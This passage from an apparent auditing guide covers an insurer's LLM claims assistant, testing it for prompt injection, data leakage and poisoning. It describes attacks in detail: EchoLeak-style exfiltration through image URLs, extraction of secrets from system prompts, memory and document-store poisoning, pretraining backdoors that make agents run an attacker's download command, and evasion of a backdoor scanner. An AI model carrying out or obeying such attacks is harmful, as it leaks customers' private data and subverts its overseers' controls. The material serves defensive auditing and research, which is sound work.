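A hidden instruction can now affect only the three fields on the form, none of which can contain a recipient or a command. It could still change a question about progress into a request to withdraw the claim, so the client should ask the customer to confirm anything that could cost them money. It could also alter the invoice total, but a dishonest repairer could do that anyway by printing a different number.

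Limiting the assistant to the eight types makes it less capable. If 15% of emails fitted none of them, handlers would receive 750 a day. At three minutes each, that is 37.5 hours of work, or about five full-time staff. The insurer might reasonably keep the more flexible assistant for some emails, but it should consider this extra work and the marker results before deciding.

Meta acknowledges that a system can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a person approves a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't prevent less severe results of an injection, such as false information in a reply. The auditor would still need to test whether the standard replies are correct.

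### Are models becoming harder to fool?

OWASP and David C say developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but shouldn't expect to remove it. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM. AI companies report that their newer models resist more attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model behind both as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites an earlier Anthropic card in which adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

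These positions are compatible because a rate can fall without reaching zero. The wide variation in a model's rate between tests is a harder problem. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in tests that Anthropic published in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. On Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard for another benchmark, the same model's rate is 10.7%, the lowest of five models. The highest is 29.6%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

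If each attempt on the graphical interface had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The actual rate was no higher after 200, which suggests that some test situations were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. The insurer can't tell from the average whether its invoices would be easy or hard to attack.

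TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks rarely worked when sent directly to GPT-5.6 but succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. The claims assistant receives most of its untrusted text this way.

Progress is also uneven. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but that its resistance to attacks on agents was broadly comparable to that of earlier models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card placed this finding under a reassuring headline. Both accounts could be right, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. Anthropic also reported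 in its September card that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. For the insurer, such a claim could come from a chat user pretending to be a claims manager.

The evidence supports the insurer choosing a newer model when it can and rerunning the marker test after the change. It doesn't support giving the assistant wider permissions just because its model scored well.

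### What an auditor may conclude from a clean test

If the assistant obeys none of the markers, the auditor should check that the markers could have worked before reporting the result. One way is to run them on a second copy of the assistant that uses a weaker model and has its guardrails switched off. If that copy also ignores them, the markers are probably too weak to test anything, and the auditor needs better ones. The auditor should also check the recorded context windows to confirm that the text reached the model.

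If all 20 markers in a channel fail, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 14%. Pooling seven channels, for 140 failures, would lower that limit to about 2%, but only if all the channels were equally easy to attack. The invented results for invoices and claim forms show why they might not be.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same applies to injection tests. As with a scan, the auditor may report that the tested attacks failed through the tested channels, but not that the assistant "is not vulnerable to prompt injection".

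Testing the tools can support a stronger conclusion. If the client blocks every message about a claim to an address that isn't on file, the auditor can say so without predicting what the model will do. That conclusion depends on three things the auditor can check: the code, who can change the addresses, and whether there is another way to send a message.

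## Auditing for information leakage

An auditor checking for leakage starts from the private data and works out how each item could reach someone who isn't entitled to it. This is necessary because the client's rule on recipients only stops the claims assistant from emailing a file to a stranger. The assistant could still describe another customer's injuries in a reply to the correct address, and the rule doesn't protect copies of the file in logs or a search index.

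In March, OWASP (2026) published a separate guide to data security in generative AI. It contains 21 risks, according to SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026), a training company's summary, which lists over-broad retrieval, error messages and logs among the ways data gets out. The claims assistant has seven routes to test:

| Route | Test |
|---|---|
| Memorised training data | Ask the model to complete invented records from its training data |
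| Hidden context: instructions, tool descriptions, passwords | Export the whole context and read it as a customer would |
| Documents retrieved without a check on the user's rights | Log in as a customer and ask for a staff-only document, using its own wording |
| Mixing between customers | Log in as one customer and ask for another's claim |
| Text recovered from stored embeddings | Try to work out what invented notes contain from their embeddings alone |
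| Logs and error messages | Search all of them for planted strings |
| Output that makes a program fetch an outside address | Display a reply containing an image from a test server, and watch the server |

### Planted strings

Several of these tests use canaries, unique strings that the auditor plants in data the application should not use when replying to the tester. One example is the invented policy number QX-77310-48265, placed in another customer's claim. A model would guess those ten digits about once in ten billion tries, so if they appear in a reply, the data has leaked. Each location needs its own canary so that the auditor can tell where a leaked string came from.

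Canaries can also serve as alarms in the live system, because nobody has a good reason to open a fake claim that belongs to no customer. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of the AI Exchange, lists access to a canary "with no legitimate path" as a warning sign in multi-agent systems.

An exact search misses a canary that the assistant spells out in words or converts to Base64. The auditor can remove spaces and hyphens and decode common formats before searching, but an attacker can always invent another format. Paraphrase is a bigger problem, since a reply could reveal that a neighbour has broken a hip without including the policy number. To catch paraphrases, the auditor can plant an odd fact next to each canary, such as a claimant who fell off a ladder on a ferry, and have a person or a judging model look for that fact in any wording or language.

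### Hidden context is not a secret

OWASP's rule on hidden context is older than the 2026 list. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* told developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and noted that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and watching how it responds.

The 2026 entry, renamed "hidden context exposure", extends this advice to everything the model sees and the user doesn't. According to Invicti, OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, so its severity can range from informational to critical. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of an attacker who obtains only the names and parameters of an application's tools, and so learns which tools to target even though no password has leaked. SecureFlag recommends keeping permission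 rules and hints about staff roles out of tool descriptions.

An auditor can check most of this without attacking the application, by exporting the full context for a few test requests and asking what would happen if a customer posted each line online. "Be polite" would do no harm. "Send claims above £8,000 to the fraud team" would invite claims for £7,900, and a database password would be an emergency. Even if the £8,000 rule were moved out of the context and into the client's code, a fraudster could still estimate the threshold by submitting enough claims.

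The rule makes sense for an application that uses RAG, even though customers' private claim records enter the context, if the context contains only what the person in the conversation is allowed to see. The insurer's test plan therefore includes checks for other customers' data in both the context window and the reply.

### Two customers with the same surname

A document search can break that condition. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, a security vendor's guide, warns that standard chatbot interfaces don't pass users' permissions on to the store of embeddings. The store finds the passages closest in meaning to a question, so a customer who asks about suspicious claims might get passages from the staff fraud manual. Wiz advises attaching access rights to each document and applying them before the search ranks the results. Filtering afterwards is riskier because the manual has already been retrieved,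 and a fault in the filter can expose it. It can also leave the customer with no useful passages if those from the manual fill the top results.

Data gets mixed between customers for a similar reason. tianpan.co (2026), a software blog, explains that an application assembles the model's context from conversation history, memory, documents and session data. If one of those steps doesn't check whose data it is fetching, the model receives another person's data and answers accurately from it. Safety training wouldn't prevent this, because the model can't detect that the record belongs to someone else.

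Suppose the auditor tests for both faults by creating accounts for two unrelated customers, Maria Nowak and Peter Nowak. Each account has a claim, a scanned medical letter and several old conversations, each with its own canary. A third account belongs to Peter's wife, Ewa, who is named on his policy and is allowed to see his claim.

1. As Maria, ask about her own items, 20 times for each. If the assistant can't find them, its failure to find Peter's proves little.
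2. Still as Maria, ask about each of Peter's items 60 times: by name, by claim number and by description ("the kitchen fire in Leeds"). In half of these requests, claim to be his wife.
3. Log out, log in as Peter in the same browser, and repeat. This can reveal a session that belongs to the browser instead of the customer.
4. As Ewa, ask about Peter's claim.
5. Search the recorded context windows and replies for every canary.

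The first two steps might give these results:

| Item | Maria's canary in her context | Peter's canary in Maria's context | Peter's canary in a reply to Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim record | 20 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Medical letter | 11 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Old conversation | 20 of 20 | 7 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Peter's old conversations reached Maria's context seven times because the memory search uses surnames. A tester who read only the replies would miss this and pass the assistant, but a differently worded question might have brought the conversations into the reply. The result for medical letters is not very reassuring either, because the assistant found only 11 of Maria's own, so poor text extraction may be hiding an access fault.

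The insurer can fix the memory search by using the customer number from the login. The auditor should then repeat the whole test, including Ewa's part, because a stricter rule could lock her out of a claim she has a right to see.

Some mix-ups happen only when two requests arrive together. If one overlapping request in 1,000 goes wrong, the auditor needs to test about 3,000 overlapping requests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Even if only 1,000 of the insurer's 5,000 daily emails overlapped, this fault would expose someone's data about once a day. Reading the code may be quicker than testing. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, recommends tying each session to the authenticated user and never serving one user's cached response to another if it contains private text, and an auditor can check for both.

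### Training data, embeddings and logs

The insurer doesn't train its model, but the provider's training data may contain secrets. If a developer at the insurer ever published a password, the insurer should replace it, whether or not a model has memorised it. SC Media warns that a provider may store, log or reuse the text people enter in prompts, so the auditor should also check whether the contract lets the provider train on customers' emails.

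If the insurer later fine-tunes a model (trains an existing one further on its own data), it can test for memorisation directly. It could add 50 invented claims with random ten-digit reference numbers to the training data and hold back another 50. After training, the tester gives the model the start of each claim and asks for the number. A correct answer for a claim in the first group is strong evidence of memorisation, and the second group shows how often the model succeeds by luck. If the model gives no correct answers, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't memorised the numbers, because a different prompt might have brought one out. Models tend to memorise repeated text more readily, so some of the invented claims should appear several times in the training data.

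Embeddings look like meaningless lists of numbers, but OWASP counts them among the places where data can leak, according to Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters*. Someone who steals an embedding **u** and has access to the same embedding model can make a guess about the text, turn the guess into an embedding **v**, and measure how close the two are:

similarity = (**u** · **v**) ÷ (|**u**| × |**v**|)

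The guess whose embedding is closest to the original's is the most likely to be right. An auditor could give a tester the embeddings of 100 invented medical notes and a list of 20 possible diagnoses. Random guessing would get about five right. If the tester got 60 right, the insurer would have to protect its embeddings as carefully as the letters themselves. Before running this test, the auditor should check whether the database stores the original text beside each embedding. Many databases do, and a thief could then read the text without guessing. When a customer has a letter deleted, its embedding should be deleted too. Elevate Consult points out that the insurer can't verify this without records that link each embedding to its source.

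Auditors can easily overlook logs because they are part of the security system. CrowdStrike's *Data Leakage* lists debug and audit logs that store sensitive content in plain text, and the context windows recorded for this audit are one example. After the test with the Nowaks, the auditor can search every log, error report and backup for their canaries and list who can open each one.

OWASP suggests hashing or summarising the details of tool calls before logging them. A hash is a scrambled value that nobody can directly unscramble, but a plain hash gives a ten-digit policy number little protection, because a single graphics card can hash all ten billion possible numbers in under a minute and look for a match. A hash that also depends on a secret key, stored away from the logs, prevents this.

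### What personal-data detectors miss

A company can use a personal-data detector to look for leaks from any of these routes, but the best-known detectors work best on data with a regular format. A Stanford lecture shows a WhatsApp conversation that someone had given to ChatGPT, after a detector called Presidio had processed it. Presidio had replaced the phone numbers, but a name still appeared, though it may be a stand-in, along with a remark that "this mother" was willing to share information. Details like these can identify someone even without a name, and a claims file is full of them. For example, a pattern for names or numbers would not match anything in "the head teacher who broke her hip at the village fete".

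Small error rates also add up over a long document. If a detector finds each personal detail 95% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 20 details in a medical report is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

About two-thirds of such reports would still contain at least one detail after masking. Masking reports before they reach the model still reduces the data at risk, but the insurer can't treat the result as anonymous.

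An auditor should test the detector on the insurer's own documents, after people have marked every personal detail in them. The auditor should report a separate result for each language, because a pattern for British postcodes won't match a Polish address. The auditor should also rerun some of the documents with the details in Base64 or spelled out in words, since an attacker can ask the model to write them that way.

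### An experiment in keeping secrets

Fixed secrets should be easier to protect than personal data. Deep and colleagues, most of them from Swept AI, which sells security tests, put three secrets in a system prompt: an access token, a database ID and an escalation code. They built an attacking program that sent ten prompts per round, kept the five that scored best, and rewrote them for the next round. It also tried new ideas from a library of more than 40 strategies. The attacker and the target both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The program made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

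A reply scored 0.3 for each secret it contained, plus smaller amounts for the bot's name and for long phrases copied from the prompt. A reply with all three secrets would score 0.9, which the researchers considered a critical leak.

| Configuration | Critical leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | Round 9 |
| Pattern filter and classifier on the input | Round 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against disclosure | Round 49 |
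| Tags around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | None in 500 rounds |

Every defence that relied on the model to protect the secrets failed when used alone. The input filter, which didn't rely on the target model, failed even sooner. Critical leaks usually came suddenly, after many rounds of near-zero scores. Combining the defences worked better than the paper's headline suggests. Without the output filter, the combined defences let something through in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.1, too low for any reply to have contained a recognisable secret.

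The output filter is ordinary code that blocks a reply if it contains strings from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included it. (They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so the smaller figure may be the total for each configuration.)

This result is weaker than it sounds because the filter and the scoring system checked for almost the same thing. If the model had written the access token in Base64, the reply would have passed the filter and scored zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss reworded or encoded leaks. The program also learned from its scores, so it would have had no reason to build on a prompt that obtained an encoded token, whereas a human attacker would have decoded the token. The experiment is good evidence that the filter stops word-for-word copies,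 but not that the secrets were safe. Deep and colleagues also don't report how many harmless replies the filter blocked.

For passwords, it is better to follow the researchers' other advice and keep them out of the prompt, so that there is nothing to extract. That isn't possible for personal data, which the claims assistant needs to answer questions. There is also no fixed list of personal data for an exact-match filter to block, because Peter's address is correct in a reply to Peter but a leak in a reply to Maria.

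The insurer could still use part of the idea. Policy, claim and bank account numbers have known formats, so the client could find them in a reply and block any that don't belong to the customer it has identified. That would catch some mix-ups that got past the access checks, but not a description of Peter's injuries in new words, so the checks on what enters the context are still the more important protection.

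### EchoLeak

The last route in the first table caused one of the best-known flaws in an AI product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the email's hidden instructions. Its answer would include an image whose web address contained the stolen data. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent that address, including the data, to the attacker.

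*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public sources. Four boundaries failed. The last column of this table shows the paper's mapping, translated into the 2026 OWASP names.

| Boundary | What went wrong | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email to model | The injection classifier missed instructions that read like ordinary business text | Prompt injection |
| Outside email to internal files | Copilot used both to answer the same question | Excessive agency |
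| Answer to screen | The filter for outside links missed one way of writing them | Improper output handling |
| Screen to internet | The list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses | Improper output handling; sensitive information disclosure |

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May 2025, before Aim Security published it, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes the kinds of links and images involved in the flaw from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails out of some answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

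Improper output handling is the catalogue entry that would have led an auditor most directly to the missing control, especially since OWASP widened it in 2026, but OWASP now ranks it last. An auditor who stopped at prompt injection might have recommended a classifier, which Microsoft already had.

Most guardrails would have had trouble too. A filter for harmful topics wouldn't normally block a project summary, and a personal-data detector might find nothing personal in one. A rule on message recipients, like the insurer's, wouldn't have applied because Copilot never sent a message. The guardrail most likely to help is a rule in the software that displays the answer, allowing images only from approved addresses. Copilot had such a rule, so the auditor also has to check that no approved service will forward a request to another site.

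Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against the attack, but they ran no experiments, and their ratings don't always match their text. In their table, they rate using only internal sources by default as failing to stop the theft. In the text, they argue that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The argument in the text is more convincing, because instructions that never reach the model can't affect its answer.

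In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In a related attack called ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read a malicious email in a connected Gmail account and visited a URL containing data from the inbox. The request came from the agent's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer could have missed it.

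The insurer can test for this kind of leak without fooling the model. In the safe copy, the auditor edits a finished reply to include an image from a test server, then opens the reply in the chat window, in several email programs and on a claims handler's screen. If the test server receives a request, anyone who can influence the assistant's replies may be able to get data out the same way. The server's log shows which machine made the request, so it would reveal whether the insurer's own servers fetched the image. The client can remove images and outside links from replies before displaying them. The insurer should send emails as plain text without links to outside sites, because it doesn't control what its customers' email programs load.

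## Auditing for data and model poisoning

An audit for poisoning checks for harmful data that someone has planted in the application or its underlying model, possibly long before the audit. The insurer can inspect only some of the places where this could have happened, so the auditor should start by separating those from the rest.

| Place | Who could plant poison | Who can look for it | The insurer's access |
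|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data, the mass of text a model first learns from | Anyone who can publish on the web | The model's developer | None |
| Fine-tuning data, a smaller set of examples for later training | Contractors and staff who write examples, or customers whose emails end up in them | Whoever does the fine-tuning | None, unless the insurer fine-tunes a model itself |
| Document store | Brokers, staff, and anyone whose text an automatic job copies in | The insurer | Full |
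| Memory | Anyone whose text enters a conversation, including repairers | The insurer | Full, if it runs the memory itself |

In Zhou and colleagues' scheme for rented models, the provider runs everything up to the API, and the customer controls only how the context is assembled. An insurer that rents a model can therefore test its own data store and memory directly, but has to rely on the provider's answers about training data.

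Data poisoning often creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger.

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training text, as researchers had assumed. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more documents as training sets grew. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

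Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and ended with 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learnt the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), each on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

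The researchers measured the attack's success by how much the trigger increased the perplexity (unpredictability) of the models' output. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. For that model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training set. Poisoning 0.1% of the training set, the share in an earlier study, would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

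This backdoor was very simple, and the gibberish it produced does little damage. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour such as bypassing safety rules, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The team tested the models straight after pre-training, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In a side experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

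The experiment also assumed that the documents had reached the training set. Anthropic considers getting them there the attacker's main difficulty, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### Getting poison into a model and keeping it there

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in training data. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real systems. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove unsuitable text:

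0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which is feasible with automation.

A more damaging backdoor seems to require far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted documents, which made up 0.1% of the training text, stated in ordinary prose that the trigger should lead to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. When the trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. On ordinary command-line tasks, the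 poisoned agents issued the command in 0.0% of samples and performed about as well as clean ones.

The 92.7% result took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker would have to comment on almost 400 million pages to get 500,000 documents into the training set. So the 250-document result doesn't show that a few hundred web pages could make the insurer's model forward claim files.

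It is unclear whether larger models are at greater risk. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, and their larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. Under 15% of the effect remained at 709 million parameters, compared with about 40% at 65 million. All these models are probably much smaller than the one the insurer rents.

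Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and fewer outsiders can write to them. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked on over 90% of requests with the trigger. Preference training on clean pairs of better and worse answers then deactivated the backdoor. But the same kind of training barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor, so an auditor can't assume that a provider's later training removes earlier poison. If the insurer fine-tuned a model on its own past emails, a single repairer who wrote often could have written as many of them as the study poisoned.

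### Document stores

An attacker who can write to the insurer's own data may need only one document. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG, an early attack on document stores, succeeded 90% of the time on standard question sets. The planted text had to rank high enough in the search to reach the model and then lead it to the wrong answer. In a later benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk.

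Several defences from 2026 act after the search, because poisoned text can rank high without looking unusual. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) assumes that the search will return poison. *ShieldRAG* (2026) looks for further evidence, removes claims that conflict with it or lack support, and uses the model's own knowledge as a supplement. That supplement may work well for general knowledge, but training does not teach a model what excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) the insurer charges for floods. If the store held one genuine wording and three copies of a false one, the false one might also appear to have more support.

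*RAGuard* (2026) is unusually clear about its limits. It covers false facts planted by someone with write access to the store, but excludes hidden instructions, matters of opinion, floods of irrelevant passages and backdoor triggers, among other attacks. An insurer buying protection against "RAG poisoning" should ask the vendor which attacks the product covers and which it excludes. The insurer should also test the product on its own policy wordings, since *Semantic Chameleon* reports that one filter for improbable text had limited effect on technical documents.

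### Memory

Memory is harder to protect because the assistant writes to it during normal work. Some early results came from conditions that favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an attack that, according to its developers, planted false notes over 95% of the time and changed later behaviour over 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely in idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that earlier attackers needed direct access to the memory or the agent. Another attack required the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

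Memory poisoning is still a serious risk. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that got 91% to 97% of tasks right with clean memory. Poisoned notes shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's goal. Cleaning the memory reduced the rate to 27% overall, with 8% at the benchmark's first difficulty level and 37% at its third. Notes from tools or other agents did more damage than those from users' messages. The insurer's auditor should therefore plant false notes in a repairer's invoice as well as in chat messages.

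According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and recalling notes freely helps agents with long tasks but also makes them easier to poison, and defences against prompt injection only partly address this. The insurer could let the assistant save only a few kinds of note, such as a customer's preferred language, and have it look up everything else in the claims database.

### Why guardrails and ordinary tests miss poisoning

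Most guardrails look for text that is harmful or resembles an attack, so they would miss a false passage such as "The excess for flood damage is £0". A reply that repeats the passage is polite, relevant and free of personal data. A guardrail that compares replies with the retrieved passages would also allow the reply, because it matches the false passage.

Triggers made of ordinary words are just as hard to filter. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested input scanners on triggers for models that handle both text and images. The scanners, including two classifiers for prompt injection, flagged almost none of the prompts with an inserted trigger word. However, a gibberish detector caught 70% of the prompts in which the trigger replaced letters with lookalike characters.

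Testers are unlikely to find a trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and a scanner that tried one per second would need 79 years to try them all. But harmless requests can also activate some backdoors. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), triggers of two or three ordinary words worked more than 96% of the time, and up to 0.3% of harmless requests also activated the backdoors. At 0.3%, a tester who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have a 95% chance of activating the backdoor at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), but would notice only by checking the log for tool calls that nobody had asked for. At 0.1%, the rate for longer triggers, the chance falls to 63%.

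Limits on what the assistant can do work whatever the trigger is, so Hu and colleagues recommend minimal permissions, lists of allowed actions and human confirmation of risky ones. The insurer's rule on recipients would stop a backdoored model from emailing a claim file to a stranger, just as it stops a model that is following instructions in an invoice, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from quoting the wrong excess.

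### Scanning a model for backdoors

Someone who has a model's weights can search the model itself for a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally come before a user's message, which often makes it output fragments of its training data. It then tests strings that recur in these fragments as possible triggers and looks for signs of a backdoor, such as output that suddenly becomes much less random.

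*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that this approach detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. That is 88%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 95%. The test included only 13 clean models, so the actual false-positive rate could still be about 20%. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response and less well on those that trigger open-ended behavior, such as writing insecure code.

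The scanner depends on memorisation, which may not always occur. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak evidence of it in a backdoor trained for the study. The paper's method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should differ most on prompts close to the hidden behaviour, and the auditor reads those prompts for clues. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter, trigger prompts stood out from ordinary ones by 204 standard deviations. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to notice related prompts, which stood out by only about 4. The researchers also added some trigger-related prompts to the test collection by hand, and a real auditor's collection might contain none.

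Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of the clean original from those of the fine-tuned version and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token. Ordinary fine-tuning also amplifies some tokens, so the method compares each token's score *s* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

*z* = (*s* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

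In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, though those models had fewer than a billion parameters. An attacker who trained the model to keep the method's statistic low escaped detection every time without weakening the backdoor.

The insurer can't use any of these scanners on its rented model, because it doesn't have the weights. It could scan an open guard model that it runs itself, which an attacker might have backdoored to pass any email containing a certain phrase. A clean scan would be evidence only against a simple backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, calls traditional detection methods obsolete for LLMs. It recommends combining careful data sourcing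 and checks on a model's origin with runtime filters and monitoring.

### Provenance, signatures and inventories

A provenance record shows where a model or document came from and who has changed it. The insurer can ask the rented model's provider what sources it trains on, how it screens them and whether it tests for backdoors. If the provider answers only in general terms, the auditor should note that in the report.

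If the insurer downloads a model, the auditor can check the publisher's signature. The publisher calculates a hash of the model files, which changes if anyone alters them, and signs the hash with a private key. The insurer recalculates the hash and verifies the signature with the publisher's public key. A match shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but not that the training data was clean. In the scenario that Hu and colleagues studied, the developer doesn't know about the poison and would sign the backdoored model in good faith.

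A component inventory lists every model, dataset, software library and document source in the application, with its version. It can't detect poisoning, but it lets the insurer respond quickly when others find it, as researchers did when they identified the malicious Guardrails AI package in May. As with the register of approved documents, the auditor should test the inventory by choosing ten components from the running system and looking them up in the inventory.

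### Permissions, review and snapshots

The insurer has much more control over its own document store. The auditor can list every account and automated job that can write to it, then try to upload a document from an account that shouldn't have access. Permissions don't stop an authorized broker, or a thief with the broker's password, from uploading a false wording.

A second employee compares each new wording with the signed original. A person can easily miss one changed figure in 40 pages, so software should highlight the differences. The auditor can test this review by submitting 20 wordings with one false figure each and counting how many the reviewers approve.

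The insurer can also compare the store with a trusted snapshot, a verified copy kept on a system that the store's users can't change. Every document that is new, missing or different needs an explanation. The comparison should include the passages and embeddings that the search uses, since an attacker could alter a passage without changing the original document. The comparison won't reveal poison that was already present when the insurer took the snapshot.

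Snapshots are less useful for memory, which changes all day. It is better to record the source of each note, including the conversation it came from and the documents in context at the time.

### Planting a false clause

Even if the approval step blocks all 20 false wordings that the auditor uploads from the insurer's test plan, the auditor should find out what would happen if one got through.

The real policy sets the excess for flood damage at £350. The auditor writes a clause that sets the excess at £17, a figure that appears nowhere else in the store. The test runs on the safe copy, so no customer can act on the wrong figure.

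1. Save a snapshot of the store and memory. Ask 100 differently worded questions about flood cover from invented customers' accounts.
2. Add the clause directly to the store, bypassing approval, and repeat the questions.
3. Record how often the clause enters the context and how often the reply repeats it.
4. Remove the clause by the insurer's normal procedure and repeat the questions in new conversations.
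5. Find and delete any remaining copies, then ask again.

The results might look like this:

| Stage | £17 in the context | £17 in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Clause in the store | 64 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Clause removed | 4 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Answer cache cleared | 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Memory notes deleted | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

While the clause was in the store, the search retrieved it for 64% of questions, and the model repeated it in 75% of those cases, which gives the 48%. To try to lower both numbers, the insurer could limit the search to documents with a recorded approval and have the client send a question to a claims handler if two passages give different amounts.

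Removing the clause wasn't enough. Eight of the 11 wrong replies came from the answer cache, where the client keeps replies to common questions to avoid calling the model again. The other three came from the assistant's memory, where it had saved notes such as "told customer flood excess is £17".

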